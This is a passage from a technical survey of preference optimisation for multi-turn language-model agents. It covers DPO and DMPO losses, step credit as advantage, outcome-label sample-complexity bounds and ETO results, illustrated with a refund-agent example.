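Xiong, Shi and colleagues state that their loss is valid only for deterministic transitions. It therefore suits a Python interpreter, which normally returns the same result for the same code, but not conversations with a person or another language model, whose replies vary. They also give a rough limit on the size of the problem. With at least 90% probability, the surprises in an attempt add up to no more than four times the square root of their summed variances. In the server example this limit is 1.2, larger than the whole range of the reward.

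They propose training a second model to estimate $V$ and adding the estimated surprises to the loss as a margin. In the server example, the margin would be 1 and the apology would keep its probability. But much of DPO's appeal was that it needed no separate value model, and they did not test this version.

Real faults are often easier to recover from than the one in the example. *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026) simulates tool faults for online training. With a 25% chance of a fault on each call, about three quarters of attempts have at least one. Temporary errors, which the agent can handle by retrying, are the most common type and make up 45% of the mixture by weight, while outages that last for the rest of the attempt make up only 10%. An agent that apologises instead of retrying after a temporary error has made a mistake, so its action explains part of the difference in reward. An offline dataset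 with both kinds of fault would contain some pairs that teach recovery and others that punish the agent for bad luck.

I found no experiment that measures this bias in offline training. The nearest evidence is from online training. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model with tools that failed at random, then tested it without failures. Low failure rates during training had little effect, but performance dropped clearly at 10%. The paper's explanation is that failures leave too few successful attempts to learn from, which is a different problem from the missing surprises.

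### DMPO and the occupancy measure

When transitions are deterministic, so that each state and action lead to one next state, the normalising terms $Z(s)$ cancel along an attempt. They cancel because each action's log-ratio depends on $Q$, which already contains the next state's $\beta\log Z$. Shi and colleagues took another route to a many-turn loss, which they call DMPO, starting from the premise that $Z(s)$ cannot cancel over many turns because it depends on the current state. This would be true if each log-ratio depended only on the action's immediate reward, but it is wrong for the deterministic transitions defined in their own task description. Ma, Kong and colleagues (2025) repeat the premise in *SDPO*.

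DMPO is still worth understanding, because it gives early steps more weight than late ones. It replaces the price on changing the policy with a price on changing the state-action occupancy measure. This is the share of an agent's steps that it spends taking action $a$ in state $s$, with later steps discounted. Numbering the steps from 0, as Shi and colleagues do, it is

$$d^\pi(s,a)=\frac{\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\,P(s_t=s,\,a_t=a\mid\pi)}{\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t}$$

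Constraining the occupancy measure rather than the policy is meant to reduce compounding errors. It encourages actions that lead back to familiar states, whereas a policy constraint gives the agent little guidance in states that the demonstrations never reached.

The new objective is to maximise $\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[r(s,a)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(d^\pi\,\|\,d^{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}})$, where $r(s,a)$ is the reward for a single step. If any distribution over states and actions were allowed, the solution would be

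$$d^{*}(s,a)=\frac{1}{Z}\,d^{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(s,a)\,e^{r(s,a)/\beta}\qquad\text{so}\qquad r(s,a)=\beta\log\frac{d^{*}(s,a)}{d^{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(s,a)}+\beta\log Z$$

$Z$ is now the same for all states. In a discounted sum of rewards over $T$ steps, $\beta\log Z$ has a total weight of $(1-\gamma^T)/(1-\gamma)$, which depends on $T$, so the terms do not cancel if the two attempts differ in length. Shi and colleagues therefore divide each attempt's sum by this weight, a step they call length normalisation. Each side then contains $\beta\log Z$ exactly once, so the terms cancel.

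The last step turns occupancy measures back into policies. A state contains the full history, so an agent can reach it in only one way. The probability of reaching $s_t$ and taking $a_t$ is the product of all action probabilities up to and including step $t$, multiplied by the environment's probabilities. The latter cancel from the ratio, leaving

$$\log\frac{d^{\pi}(s_t,a_t)}{d^{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(s_t,a_t)}=\sum_{k=0}^{t}\log\frac{\pi(a_k\mid s_k)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_k\mid s_k)}$$

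(The published product stops at $t-1$, one step short of what the final formula requires.) The first action appears in the ratio for every later step, while the last action appears only once. Collecting the terms for each action gives it the weight

$$\phi(t,T)=\frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma^T}\sum_{k=t}^{T-1}\gamma^k=\frac{\gamma^t\,(1-\gamma^{T-t})}{1-\gamma^T}$$

The DMPO loss is the many-turn DPO loss with each log-ratio multiplied by a weight $\phi(t,T)$. For $\gamma=0.9$ and $T=10$, the weights at steps 0, 5 and 9 are 1, 0.37 and 0.06. As $\gamma$ approaches 0, only the first action counts. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the weights decrease linearly as $(T-t)/T$.

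Despite its name, length normalisation does not give long and short attempts equal influence. It equalises the weight on $\log Z$, but the total weight on the log-ratios still grows with length unless $\gamma$ is small:

| Steps in the attempt | Many-turn DPO | DMPO, γ = 0.5 | DMPO, γ = 0.9 | DMPO, γ close to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 3 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.0 | 4.6 | 5.5 |
| 20 | 20 | 2.0 | 7.2 | 10.5 |

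DMPO does not solve the problem of luck either. In the server example, the apology is the last of five actions, so its weight is 0.16 with $\gamma=0.9$. The loss still lowers the apology's probability, but less strongly.

### Gaps in the DMPO derivation

Ma and colleagues object that length normalisation has no proof to justify it. It also changes the meaning of a preference, because when $\gamma$ is close to 1 it assumes that the judge compares average reward per step. A 20-step attempt with a final reward of 1 earns 0.05 per step, and a 5-step attempt with a final reward of 0.5 earns 0.1. Under the normalised model, the judge would therefore favour the shorter attempt, although the outcome label favours the longer one.

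They also argue that DMPO discounts twice, since the occupancy measure already contains $\gamma^t$. This objection is weaker because the second discount comes from assuming that judges compare discounted returns, which is a choice about how to model preferences. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024) make the same choice in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, a theoretical analysis that also uses occupancy measures.

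A more basic problem is that there may be no policy that produces the distribution $d^*$. Take a shortened refund task in which the agent picks an item and then refunds it, with a reward of 1 for refunding the right one. The reference policy picks each item half the time, so with $\gamma$ close to 1, picking the right item, picking the wrong one, refunding the right one and refunding the wrong one each make up a quarter of its steps. With $\beta=0.5$, the formula for $d^*$ raises the share for refunding the right item to 71% and leaves about 10% for each of the others. No policy can match these shares, because the agent must pick the right item each time before refunding it. The same problem arises whenever the reward comes only at the end, since the formula raises the share of the rewarded step without raising the shares of the steps that lead to it.

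Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the optimum may be unattainable for an arbitrary reward, because each state contains the one before it. They call DMPO a good approximation and add that, in general, no loss can rigorously optimise the objective in multi-turn dynamic environments. The telescoping sum shows that deterministic environments are an exception for the original objective, which penalises changing the policy.

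Nika and colleagues keep the occupancy measure but also enforce its constraint. They do this with Lagrange multipliers, extra variables that penalise the policy for any mismatch between how often it enters a state and how often it acts there. In a deterministic environment the multipliers simplify along each trajectory, and the resulting loss compares discounted sums of $\log(d/d^{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}})$. Their trajectories are infinite, so they do not differ in length.

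### How DMPO performs

Shi and colleagues tested the two losses with expert attempts as the chosen side and the SFT agent's attempts as the rejected side. In the "noisy" setting, the rejected attempts include some where the agent repeated actions or produced meaningless words. The table gives the average reward over three random seeds. "Unseen" tasks differ in kind from the training tasks.

| Test | Llama-2 7B, DPO | Llama-2 7B, DMPO | Mistral 7B, DPO | Mistral 7B, DMPO |
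|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 0.641 | 0.666 | 0.637 | 0.643 |
| ScienceWorld, seen | 0.601 | 0.619 | 0.700 | 0.708 |
| ScienceWorld, unseen | 0.576 | 0.584 | 0.629 | 0.651 |
| ALFWorld, seen | 0.474 | 0.433 | 0.745 | 0.742 |
| ALFWorld, unseen | 0.540 | 0.550 | 0.883 | 0.888 |

DMPO did better in eight of the ten comparisons, but several of its leads are about the size of the variation between seeds. The largest difference in the table favours plain DPO, which beat DMPO by 0.041 on seen ALFWorld tasks with Llama-2. DMPO also requires tuning $\gamma$, and the researchers searched over ten values of it as well as nine of $\beta$.

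In the "clean" setting they removed the noisy attempts and compared DMPO with ETO, Song and colleagues' method, which uses the plain many-turn loss and repeated exploration. All results are for Llama-2:

| Method | WebShop | ScienceWorld, seen | ScienceWorld, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.631 | 0.568 | 0.560 |
| ETO | 0.698 | 0.685 | 0.611 |
| DMPO | 0.701 | 0.724 | 0.617 |

DMPO clearly outperforms ETO only on seen ScienceWorld tasks. Cleaning the data made more difference than the choice of loss, raising DMPO's score from 0.666 to 0.701 on WebShop and from 0.619 to 0.724 on seen ScienceWorld tasks.

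DMPO may be most useful when the rejected attempts are long and noisy. Shi and colleagues sorted noisy ScienceWorld attempts into three groups by maximum length, with equal numbers of pairs in each. Plain DPO deteriorated quickly as the rejected attempts became longer, while DMPO stayed fairly stable. They credit length normalisation, but the discount probably explains much of this stability. On WebShop, small values of $\gamma$ worked best with noisy data and larger ones with clean data, and only a small $\gamma$ keeps the total weight from growing with length. A small $\gamma$ also gives little weight to the late steps, where an agent stuck in a loop produces most of its noise.

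Ma and colleagues made the most direct comparison of the two losses, training models with each on the same pairs from SOTOPIA's role-played conversations. With Llama-3.1 8B, the average of goal and relationship scores was 5.45 for the plain loss and 5.43 for DMPO, against 5.16 before preference training. Results with a Mistral model were similarly close. Each figure comes from one test run. Neither loss has an exact justification in this setting, because the other speaker's replies are random.

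Ma and colleagues also trained on parts of conversations with unequal numbers of turns. With three rejected turns against one chosen turn, or five against three, the model collapsed and could no longer hold a conversation. When the chosen part was longer, the model did not collapse, but results were worse than with parts of equal length. They attribute these failures to the normalising term that does not cancel. Another possible cause is that extra rejected turns give the model more ways to lower the loss by making its own sentences less likely. Dividing by length may help with this even where theory does not require it. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) divides by length for single replies, where the number of turns cannot differ, to reduce bias towards particular lengths.

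## What a verdict on a whole trajectory reveals about its steps

The many-turn loss applies one label for a whole attempt to every action in it. Whether the agent learns anything about a particular action from this label depends on what else differs between the two attempts in a pair and on how many pairs there are. To judge this, we first need a measure of how much a step contributed.

### Credit as advantage

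A step's credit is its advantage $A^\pi$ under the acting policy $\pi$. The advantage is the expected final reward after the action ($Q^\pi$) minus the expected final reward before the agent chose it ($V^\pi$).

Regret compared the agent with the best possible policy, while credit compares an action with what this agent does on average. The refund agent picks the right item half the time and does everything else well, so its credits are:

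| Step | Expected reward before the step | Credit in a successful attempt | Credit in a failed attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Looks up the order | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Reads the refund policy | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 3. Picks an item | 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 4. Issues the refund | 1 or 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the agent looked up the right order only 98% of the time, a correct lookup would raise the expected reward from 0.49 to 0.50 and earn a credit of 0.01. *Expected Reasoning-Step Return Unifies On-Policy Learning from Rewards and Teachers* (2026) uses the same definition for reasoning steps and notes that how a step's text is split into tokens affects each token's credit but not the step's total.

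Credit is different from correctness. The lookup in the failed attempt was correct but has zero credit. Credit also changes as the agent improves. Once it picks the right item 90% of the time, the right pick has a credit of only +0.1 and the wrong one −0.9. A correct action can even have negative credit if the agent handles what follows badly. If the agent reads the shop's policy in half of its attempts, and reading it lowers the success rate from 60% to 50%, then reading it has a credit of −0.05, even if the shop requires it.

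Credit also does not always match blame. If the agent picks the wrong item and then enters the wrong amount, a reviewer might blame both mistakes, but the second has zero credit because the first had already made success impossible. If the server fails after a correct refund request, no action has negative credit.

The step where an error becomes visible may also have no credit. The customer might notice the wrong item only in the final confirmation, two steps after the expected reward fell. A judge who marks the first sign of trouble would then mark the confirmation instead of the step that lowered the expected reward.

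*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) gives a theoretical reason to reward each step by its advantage instead of by $Q$. It proves that rewarding each action by its advantage under any fixed policy leaves the best policy unchanged, while rewarding it by $Q$ can produce a policy that falls short of the best by at least a third of the maximum reward. For example, rewarding $Q$ can encourage an agent to stall. Each time the refund agent rereads the order before choosing an item, $Q$ is 0.5 and the advantage is zero, so ten rereadings would earn 5 points with $Q$ as the reward and none with the advantage.

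### One weight for every step

The trajectory loss contains no estimate of credit. Let $\Delta$ be the chosen attempt's sum of log-ratios minus the rejected attempt's. For one pair, the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T_w}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t^w\mid s_t^w)-\sum_{t=1}^{T_l}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t^l\mid s_t^l)\right]$$

The factor in front of the brackets is a single number for the whole pair. At the start of training $\Delta=0$, so with $\beta=0.5$ the factor is 0.25. Every action in the successful attempt therefore gets a weight of 0.25, and every action in the failed attempt gets −0.25. The good lookup in the failed attempt gets the same negative weight as the wrong item.

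Although the loss weights every action equally, it changes some more than others. If we treat an action as one choice among several, the gradient of its log-probability with respect to its own logit is $1-\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$. This is 0.01 for a lookup with a probability of 99% and 0.5 for an item picked half the time. The loss therefore has the largest effect on choices the agent is unsure about. These include the decisive choice of item, but also choices between equally good ways of wording a message.

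### When the unwanted updates cancel

If two attempts begin with identical actions and observations, the terms for those shared steps appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel exactly. In the refund example, this removes steps 1 and 2. Step 4 remains because the attempts refund different items and are in different states when they do so. Even one different word of reasoning at step 1 would prevent exact cancellation, because the attempts would be in different states from then on. Some cancellation would still occur, because similar text tends to produce similar gradients in a neural network.

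Unwanted updates can also cancel across pairs. Suppose the reference policy produced both attempts in every pair, each attempt scores 1 or 0, and a fraction $p$ succeed. At the start of training, the average update for step $t$ is proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\mid R=1\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\mid R=0\big]=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[A^\pi(s_t,a_t)\,\nabla\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\big]}{p(1-p)}$$

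This follows because the average of $\nabla\log\pi$ over a policy's own actions is zero. With enough pairs, the updates are therefore weighted by credit, although no single pair is enough to identify that credit.

If the chosen attempt has the right item and the rejected one the wrong item in each of 100 refund pairs, every pair favours the right item. If the agent also opens its first message in one of two ways, equally often and with no effect on success, the openings will differ in about 50 pairs. The updates favouring one opening will then roughly cancel those favouring the other, leaving a net of zero, give or take 7 pairs.

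The argument fails when the two attempts come from different sources. Song and colleagues, for example, pair an expert's attempt with the agent's own. If the expert often opens with a phrase that the agent rarely uses, that phrase will be associated with the "chosen" label however many pairs are collected, and the agent will learn the expert's style along with the expert's decisions.

### Longer attempts contain more noise

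Suppose that one step decides the outcome and that every step adds unrelated noise of variance $v$ to a pair's gradient. If the decisive step contributes an average signal of size $g$, then averaging over $N$ pairs gives

$$\frac{\text{signal}}{\text{noise}}\approx\frac{g}{\sqrt{Tv/N}}=g\sqrt{\frac{N}{vT}}$$

For a fixed number of pairs, the ratio falls as one over the square root of the horizon. Going from 4 steps to 16 halves the ratio, and restoring it takes four times as many pairs.

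A larger number of decisive steps does not generally help, because the steps share a fixed amount of credit. In a deterministic environment, the expected squares of all credits in an attempt add up to $p(1-p)$, whatever its length. For the refund agent this sum is 0.25, all of it from step 3. If 16 steps contributed equally, a typical credit would be 0.125 instead of 0.5. *Expected Reasoning-Step Return* makes a similar point about tokens, where there are more actions and the effects to be estimated are smaller.

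The square root is only a rough guide. If every step uses the same skill, such as matching a description to an item in a list, the signals reinforce one another and the ratio may not fall. If an irrelevant habit recurs at every step, the noise accumulates faster, and the ratio can fall as $1/T$.

### Does DPO find credit by itself?

*From r to Q* (Rafailov et al.) argues that DPO learns to assign credit to individual steps from preferences between whole trajectories. It uses the many-turn result that, under the best policy, $\beta$ times an action's log-ratio equals its advantage, including the penalty for leaving the reference policy. For the refund agent, this value was 0.283 for the right item, −0.717 for the wrong one, and zero at the other steps. If an agent fully minimised the loss, each step's credit could therefore be calculated from its log-ratio.

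Even then the log-ratios would not show when the shop gives its reward. One shop might give a reward of 1 for a completed refund, while another might give it as soon as the agent picks the right item and take it back if the refund does not follow. Both produce the same totals, preferences and best policy, so the ambiguity is harmless for training. Rafailov and colleagues prove this equivalence for any two reward functions that differ by $\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)$, where $\Phi$ assigns a number to each state and is zero at the end.

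The larger problem is that real training uses a limited number of pairs. Suppose a single pair differs in its opening phrase and its item, and the agent initially gives both options of each choice a probability of 0.5. With $\beta=0.5$, three different policies all reach a loss of 0.405:

| Change in the policy | Probability of chosen opening | Probability of right item |
|---|---|---|
| Only the item | 0.50 | 0.80 |
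| Only the opening | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Both equally | 0.67 | 0.67 |

If the two choices have separate parameters, their gradients are equal, so gradient descent takes the third route. Distinguishing the two choices requires other pairs, in which the same opening appears in failed attempts.

In an example from Rafailov and colleagues, DPO does seem to have found the right tokens. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. They then took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and inserted two errors: a salary of 250,000 instead of 38,000, and a management position instead of an entry-level one. The log-ratios changed mainly at the two errors, even though the second came after the first. They call this evidence qualitative. The problem is also easier than an agent's, because anyone can check the salary against the post, while an agent's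 wrong choice may look reasonable until several steps later.

*Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a less favourable example, in which DPO gave nearly uniform rewards across the tokens of two replies, although it did give lower rewards to several wrong tokens. The paper uses the example to promote a rival method, and like the salary example, it covers only one pair of replies.

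*Se-DPO* (Zhao, Wang and Wu, 2026) provides the most detailed measurements, tracking token log-ratios through DPO training on chat replies. Only 56% of the tokens with the largest log-ratios early in training were still among the largest at the end. The log-ratios also fluctuated more at tokens where the reference model was uncertain (rank correlation 0.86). A large log-ratio can therefore reflect noise as well as the token's importance.

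Se-DPO multiplies each token's log-ratio by a weight. A small network computes the weight from the size of the log-ratio and the reference model's uncertainty, and updates it throughout training. In a separate run, the weights early in training were a poor guide to the final ones. Their correlation with the final values started at 0.493, and the 20% of tokens with the highest weights early in training overlapped with the final top 20% by 33.6%, compared with about 20% expected by chance.

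Updating the weights made a practical difference. The table shows results for Llama-3 8B, with preferences labelled by a reward model called ArmoRM. The first two columns give win rates against older GPT-4 models, and the last gives a judge's rating:

| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.8% | 36.2% | 8.2 |
| Weights frozen after a short warm-up | 41.2% | 38.3% | 8.1 |
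| Se-DPO | 50.6% | 43.3% | 6.9 |

Zhao and colleagues do not explain the large fall on MT-Bench. Their theory also relies on an approximation, because the normalising terms no longer cancel between the two replies when different tokens have different weights.

None of these studies compares the log-ratios with an independent measure of credit. Stable weights show that the model has converged on certain tokens, but these may be the wrong ones. Agents would allow a better test, because researchers could use rollouts to estimate each step's value separately.

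### The case that outcome labels are enough

Jia and colleagues compare the data needed by a learner that sees only the total score of each attempt with that needed by one that sees a reward for every step. They prove that, under certain conditions, the first learner needs more data by only a factor polynomial in the horizon.

Their method fits a reward function $\hat r(s,a)$ whose sums match the total scores in the data. It then fills in the missing step rewards with $\hat r$ and hands the result to an ordinary offline reinforcement-learning algorithm. The theorem needs the following premises:

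- **The total is a sum of step rewards.** Each reward depends only on the state and action at that step. An agent's outcome reward qualifies, since it can count as the reward for the last step.
- **The true reward function is among the candidates.** The learner searches a set of functions $\mathcal{R}$, whose size enters the result only through its logarithm.
- **The data are independent attempts by one fixed policy.** The SFT agent's own attempts qualify.
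- **The process is Markov.** Treating the full history as the state ensures this.
- **The data cover the policies to be evaluated.** Let $C$ be the largest factor by which a new policy takes some action in some state more often than the data policy did. $C$ must not be too large.

With high probability, the error in the estimated performance of a policy is then at most a constant times

$$T^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{N}}$$

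where $N$ is the number of attempts and $\delta$ is the probability that the guarantee fails. If $C$ stays fixed, doubling the horizon multiplies the data needed for the same guarantee by eight. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tightens this with matching upper and lower bounds, and puts the price of outcome labels at one extra factor of the horizon.

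When attempts share states, the Markov premise prevents errors in the step rewards $\hat r$ that cancel out in the data's totals from producing a wrong estimate for a new policy. Suppose there are two ways to reach a state and two ways to continue from it. Because scores are sums, the totals for three of the four combinations determine the fourth, even if no attempt in the data contains it.

Jia and colleagues extend the result to preferences that follow the Bradley-Terry model. This multiplies the error bound by $V_{\max}e^{2V_{\max}}$, where $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible total reward. The factor is about 7.4 when $V_{\max} = 1$. For DPO, they also assume deterministic transitions, a set of policies that includes the best one, and log-ratios of at most $V_{\max}/\beta$ over whole attempts. Labels from a fixed rule do not follow the Bradley-Terry model.

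The difficulty is more serious for a language-model agent because its state is its full history. Two attempts that have diverged never share a state again, so there are no combinations to fill in. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that in text generation the last state contains the whole trajectory, and $C$ therefore becomes a ratio of trajectory probabilities. This ratio can grow exponentially with the number of steps, $T$. If the data policy makes the right choice with a probability of 0.5 at each step and the new policy with 0.9, the ratio for a fully correct attempt is $1.8^T$, which is about 10 for 4 steps, 357 for 10 and 127,000 for 20.

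DPO's penalty limits the growth, but it also limits how much the agent can improve. With rewards between 0 and 1 and deterministic transitions, the best policy under the penalty makes no attempt more than $e^{1/\beta}$ times as likely as the reference policy does. For $\beta=0.5$ this limit is 7.4 at any horizon. The same limit applies to the success rate, so an agent that starts with one success in a thousand attempts could reach at most about seven in a thousand. A smaller $\beta$ allows more improvement but requires more coverage.

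In practice, a neural network may treat two histories with the same facts in almost the same way. This would restore some of the sharing that the theorem relies on, though the theorem does not quantify how much.

### Lower bounds and what they assume

Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, reaches a more pessimistic conclusion by asking how many outcomes it takes to tell whether a particular step was valid. The analysis groups states into abstract ones, such as "on track" and "off track", and assumes that each later step blurs the difference between them. Let $\eta<1$ be the largest share of the difference that can survive a step, and $\Delta_0^2$ the difference just after the step in question, both measured by a statistic called the χ² divergence. For a step that is $k$ steps from the end, a test with total error $\epsilon$ needs at least

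$$N\ge\frac{(1-\epsilon)^2}{\eta^{k}\,\Delta_0^2}$$

outcomes when the remaining difference is small. With $\Delta_0^2=0.1$, a million outcomes suffice to judge steps up to about 110 from the end if $\eta=0.9$, but only about 32 if $\eta=0.7$. Emadi confirmed the decay on artificial processes with ten states, where $\eta$ was known.

This does not contradict the theorem of Jia and colleagues, which gives no useful guarantee here because, as Emadi notes, coverage worsens exponentially with the horizon. The two results also concern different questions. If later steps usually repair an early mistake, outcomes carry little information about whether the early step was valid, but its credit is also small, so an agent trained only to succeed loses little by misjudging it.

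How well the assumption fits an agent depends on whether mistakes can be undone. Suppose that at each later step, an attempt that is on track has a 5% chance of going off track, and one that is off track has the same chance of recovering. Then $\eta=(1-2\times0.05)^2=0.81$, and the signal fades quickly. This might describe an agent searching the web, which can return from a bad page. In the refund example, an item that is right or wrong stays that way, so $\eta=1$ and the signal does not fade. Emadi gives such deterministic processes as the case without decay.

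The bound also concerns tests that use only outcomes. An agent's log shows which item the agent picked, so a learner can compare success rates after each choice. The learner then doesn't have to guess which attempts contained the mistake, but it still has to detect a small difference in success rates.

*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* proves that when success requires every step to be right, the data needed can grow at least as fast as $2^T$. An agent with an even chance of getting each of 20 steps right would succeed about once in a million attempts, leaving almost no successful attempts to prefer. SFT makes this less severe by raising accuracy per step. At 99% accuracy, 37% of 100-step attempts succeed. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* proves that even when the agent can practise, some problems need exponentially more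 data with outcome feedback than with step feedback.

Guo (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, gives a milder separation between outcome labels and step labels for the different task of training a verifier, a model that judges whether a chain of reasoning reaches the right answer. Guo claims that, for chains of $n$ steps, outcome labels require about $n/\ln n$ times as many examples as step labels, or 6.7 times for 20 steps. This applies when two models can produce the same answers through different intermediate steps, which is plausible for agents. Guo presents the result as compatible with that of Jia and colleagues, because $n/\ln n$ grows more slowly than $n$ and training a verifier is a different task from training a policy.

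The proof is less convincing than the experiment. Guo obtains the factor by combining two bounds on the verifier's error after $N$ examples, but both bounds are proportional to $n/N$ times a logarithm, and their ratio is close to 1 when $N$ is large. In the experiment, on mathematics problems averaging 14.3 steps, the measured ratio was 4.8, between the predictions of 5.4 without label noise and 4.1 with it. The experiment is useful evidence for anyone training a process reward model, but it does not measure how much data DPO needs to train an agent.

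| Result | Task | Extra data needed with outcome labels | Fit with language-model agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | Learning a policy offline | At most polynomial in the horizon | Uncertain, because full histories do not share states |
| *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* | Learning a policy offline | One factor of the horizon, or exponential if every step must be right | The exponential case matters when successes are rare |
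| Emadi | Judging whether one step was valid | Exponential in the distance to the end | Good for mistakes that later steps often repair, poor for irreversible ones |
| Guo | Learning a verifier | About $n/\ln n$ | Relevant to process reward models, not directly to DPO |

Even unlimited outcome data cannot show whether a step was correct if the step never affects the outcome, as with a policy check that never changes the refund. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies models trained to predict whether a piece of reasoning succeeded. It proves that the models' written analysis must contain information about the steps if their predictions are accurate and step correctness largely determines the outcome. The guarantee does not hold when the outcome depends only weakly, or not at all, on whether the steps are correct.

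## Preferences between whole trajectories

The simplest preference pair for an agent is two complete attempts at the same task, ranked by their outcome rewards. The best-known method that uses such pairs is exploration-based trajectory optimisation (ETO), from Song and colleagues, and later papers on preference training for agents often use it as a baseline.

### How ETO works

ETO needs a set of training tasks with an expert trajectory for each. It then proceeds as follows:

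1. Train the model on the expert trajectories with SFT.
2. Let the resulting agent attempt every training task once.
3. Pair each attempt with the expert's, mark the one with the higher outcome reward as chosen, and drop ties.
4. Freeze a copy of the current agent as the reference policy, and train the agent on the pairs with the many-turn DPO loss.
5. Return to step 2 with the updated agent, or stop.

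Given 100 refund requests as training tasks, the refund agent would fail about 50, which would yield about 50 pairs. If training raised its success rate to 80%, the next round would yield only about 20 pairs.

The expert trajectory is usually the chosen one in a pair, but not always. In WebShop, many expert trajectories came from GPT-4, and Song and colleagues kept those with a reward above 0.7. If the agent bought a better-matching product than GPT-4 did, its own trajectory would therefore be marked as chosen.

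### Results and further rounds

Song and colleagues used Llama-2 7B Chat as their main model and trained it on 1,938 WebShop tasks, 1,483 ScienceWorld tasks and 3,321 ALFWorld tasks. They ran two rounds of ETO on WebShop and ScienceWorld and one on ALFWorld. The table gives the average reward out of 100. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) adds the agent's own successful attempts to the expert data and repeats SFT, so the agent learns from exploration but not from failures.

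| Method | WebShop | ScienceWorld, seen | ScienceWorld, unseen | ALFWorld, seen | ALFWorld, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 63.1 | 67.4 | 53.0 | 60.0 | 67.2 |
| SFT, best of 10 attempts | 63.8 | 70.2 | 57.6 | 62.1 | 69.4 |
| RFT | 63.6 | 71.6 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 66.4 |
| ETO | 67.4 | 73.8 | 65.0 | 68.6 | 72.4 |

ETO scored 4 to 12 points higher than SFT and 2 to 11 points higher than RFT, which suggests that the agent learned something from failed attempts that it did not learn from more successes. In one WebShop task, the customer wanted a hair treatment in the "3pc" option. The SFT agent bought the product without selecting the option and scored 0.5, while the ETO agent selected it first and scored 1.

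The test sets are small, and the ALFWorld gains amount to 12 more successes in 140 seen tasks and 7 more in 134 unseen ones. On unseen ScienceWorld tasks, the average reward rose by 12 points, but the success rate, which the environment defines separately, rose by only 4.7. The direction of the results is more convincing than any single number, because Llama-2 13B and Mistral 7B also improved by 3 to 11 points in all six comparisons on WebShop and ScienceWorld.

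Performance on WebShop and ScienceWorld rose for two rounds of training and began to decline after the third. On ALFWorld, only the first round helped, and the second and third left the agent worse than after SFT. Song and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, because the expert trajectories stay the same and the agent explores the same tasks in every round. They also suggest that ALFWorld's all-or-nothing reward made repeated training harder.

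Changing the reference policy in every round could contribute. In *TPMM-DPO*, Fu and Xue (2026) trained a chat model for three rounds on preferences with 10% of the labels deliberately flipped. Plain iterative DPO peaked in round two and dropped in round three. They argue that errors from one round enter the next round's reference policy, and the penalty for moving away from that policy then makes them harder to correct. ETO updates its reference in the same way, but its labels come from the environment and should contain fewer outright errors. Updating the reference helped the mathematics agents of Xiong, Shi and colleagues, which made many new attempts at each problem. ETO makes only one new attempt per task, so the cause may instead be too little new data.

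### The case for whole trajectories

Whole-trajectory labels require relatively few runs of the agent. One round of ETO on ScienceWorld needs 1,483 attempts, one for each training task. Scoring every step of the expert trajectories with five rollouts per step, as some step-level methods do, would need about 107,000 runs, although most would be shorter than a full attempt.

Comparisons between whole trajectories are also based on the outcome the developer wants, so they don't need a process reward model, which could misjudge a step. Gao and colleagues, who propose comparing smaller units as well, describe trajectory-level feedback as stable and low in variance, whereas step values estimated from a few rollouts are noisy.

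A crude step-level method performed badly in an experiment by Song and colleagues. They let the agent replace one expert action, ran the task to the end, and used the final reward to label that action. With the same training settings as ETO, the average WebShop reward fell to 8.3. A learning rate ten times lower and a $\beta$ five times higher raised it to 62.8, still slightly below SFT. Mixing step-level and whole-trajectory pairs gave 64.3, compared with 67.4 for whole-trajectory pairs alone. Each step-level label came from only one continuation, so better estimates of each step's value could change these results.

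*MiroThinker* (2025), a family of open research agents, also used whole trajectories, labelled mainly by whether the final answer was correct. The developers did not use rules about plan length or the number of steps, because they found that these introduced biases and worked poorly across different kinds of task.

The drawback is that every action in an attempt gets the same weight. Song and colleagues acknowledge that ETO treats a failed attempt as wrong from its first action, even if the agent only went wrong halfway through. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) adds that training becomes inefficient and noisy when two trajectories have similar outcomes but differ in the quality of their intermediate steps.

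### Likelihood displacement

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term likelihood displacement for a drop in the average log-probability of the chosen responses during training, even as the loss falls. The lost probability may go to harmless rewordings or to serious mistakes.

Suppose the refund agent now has three options at step 3: refund the right item, refund the wrong item or refund the entire order. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. Training uses a pair in which refunding the right item is chosen and refunding the wrong item is rejected, with $\beta=0.5$.

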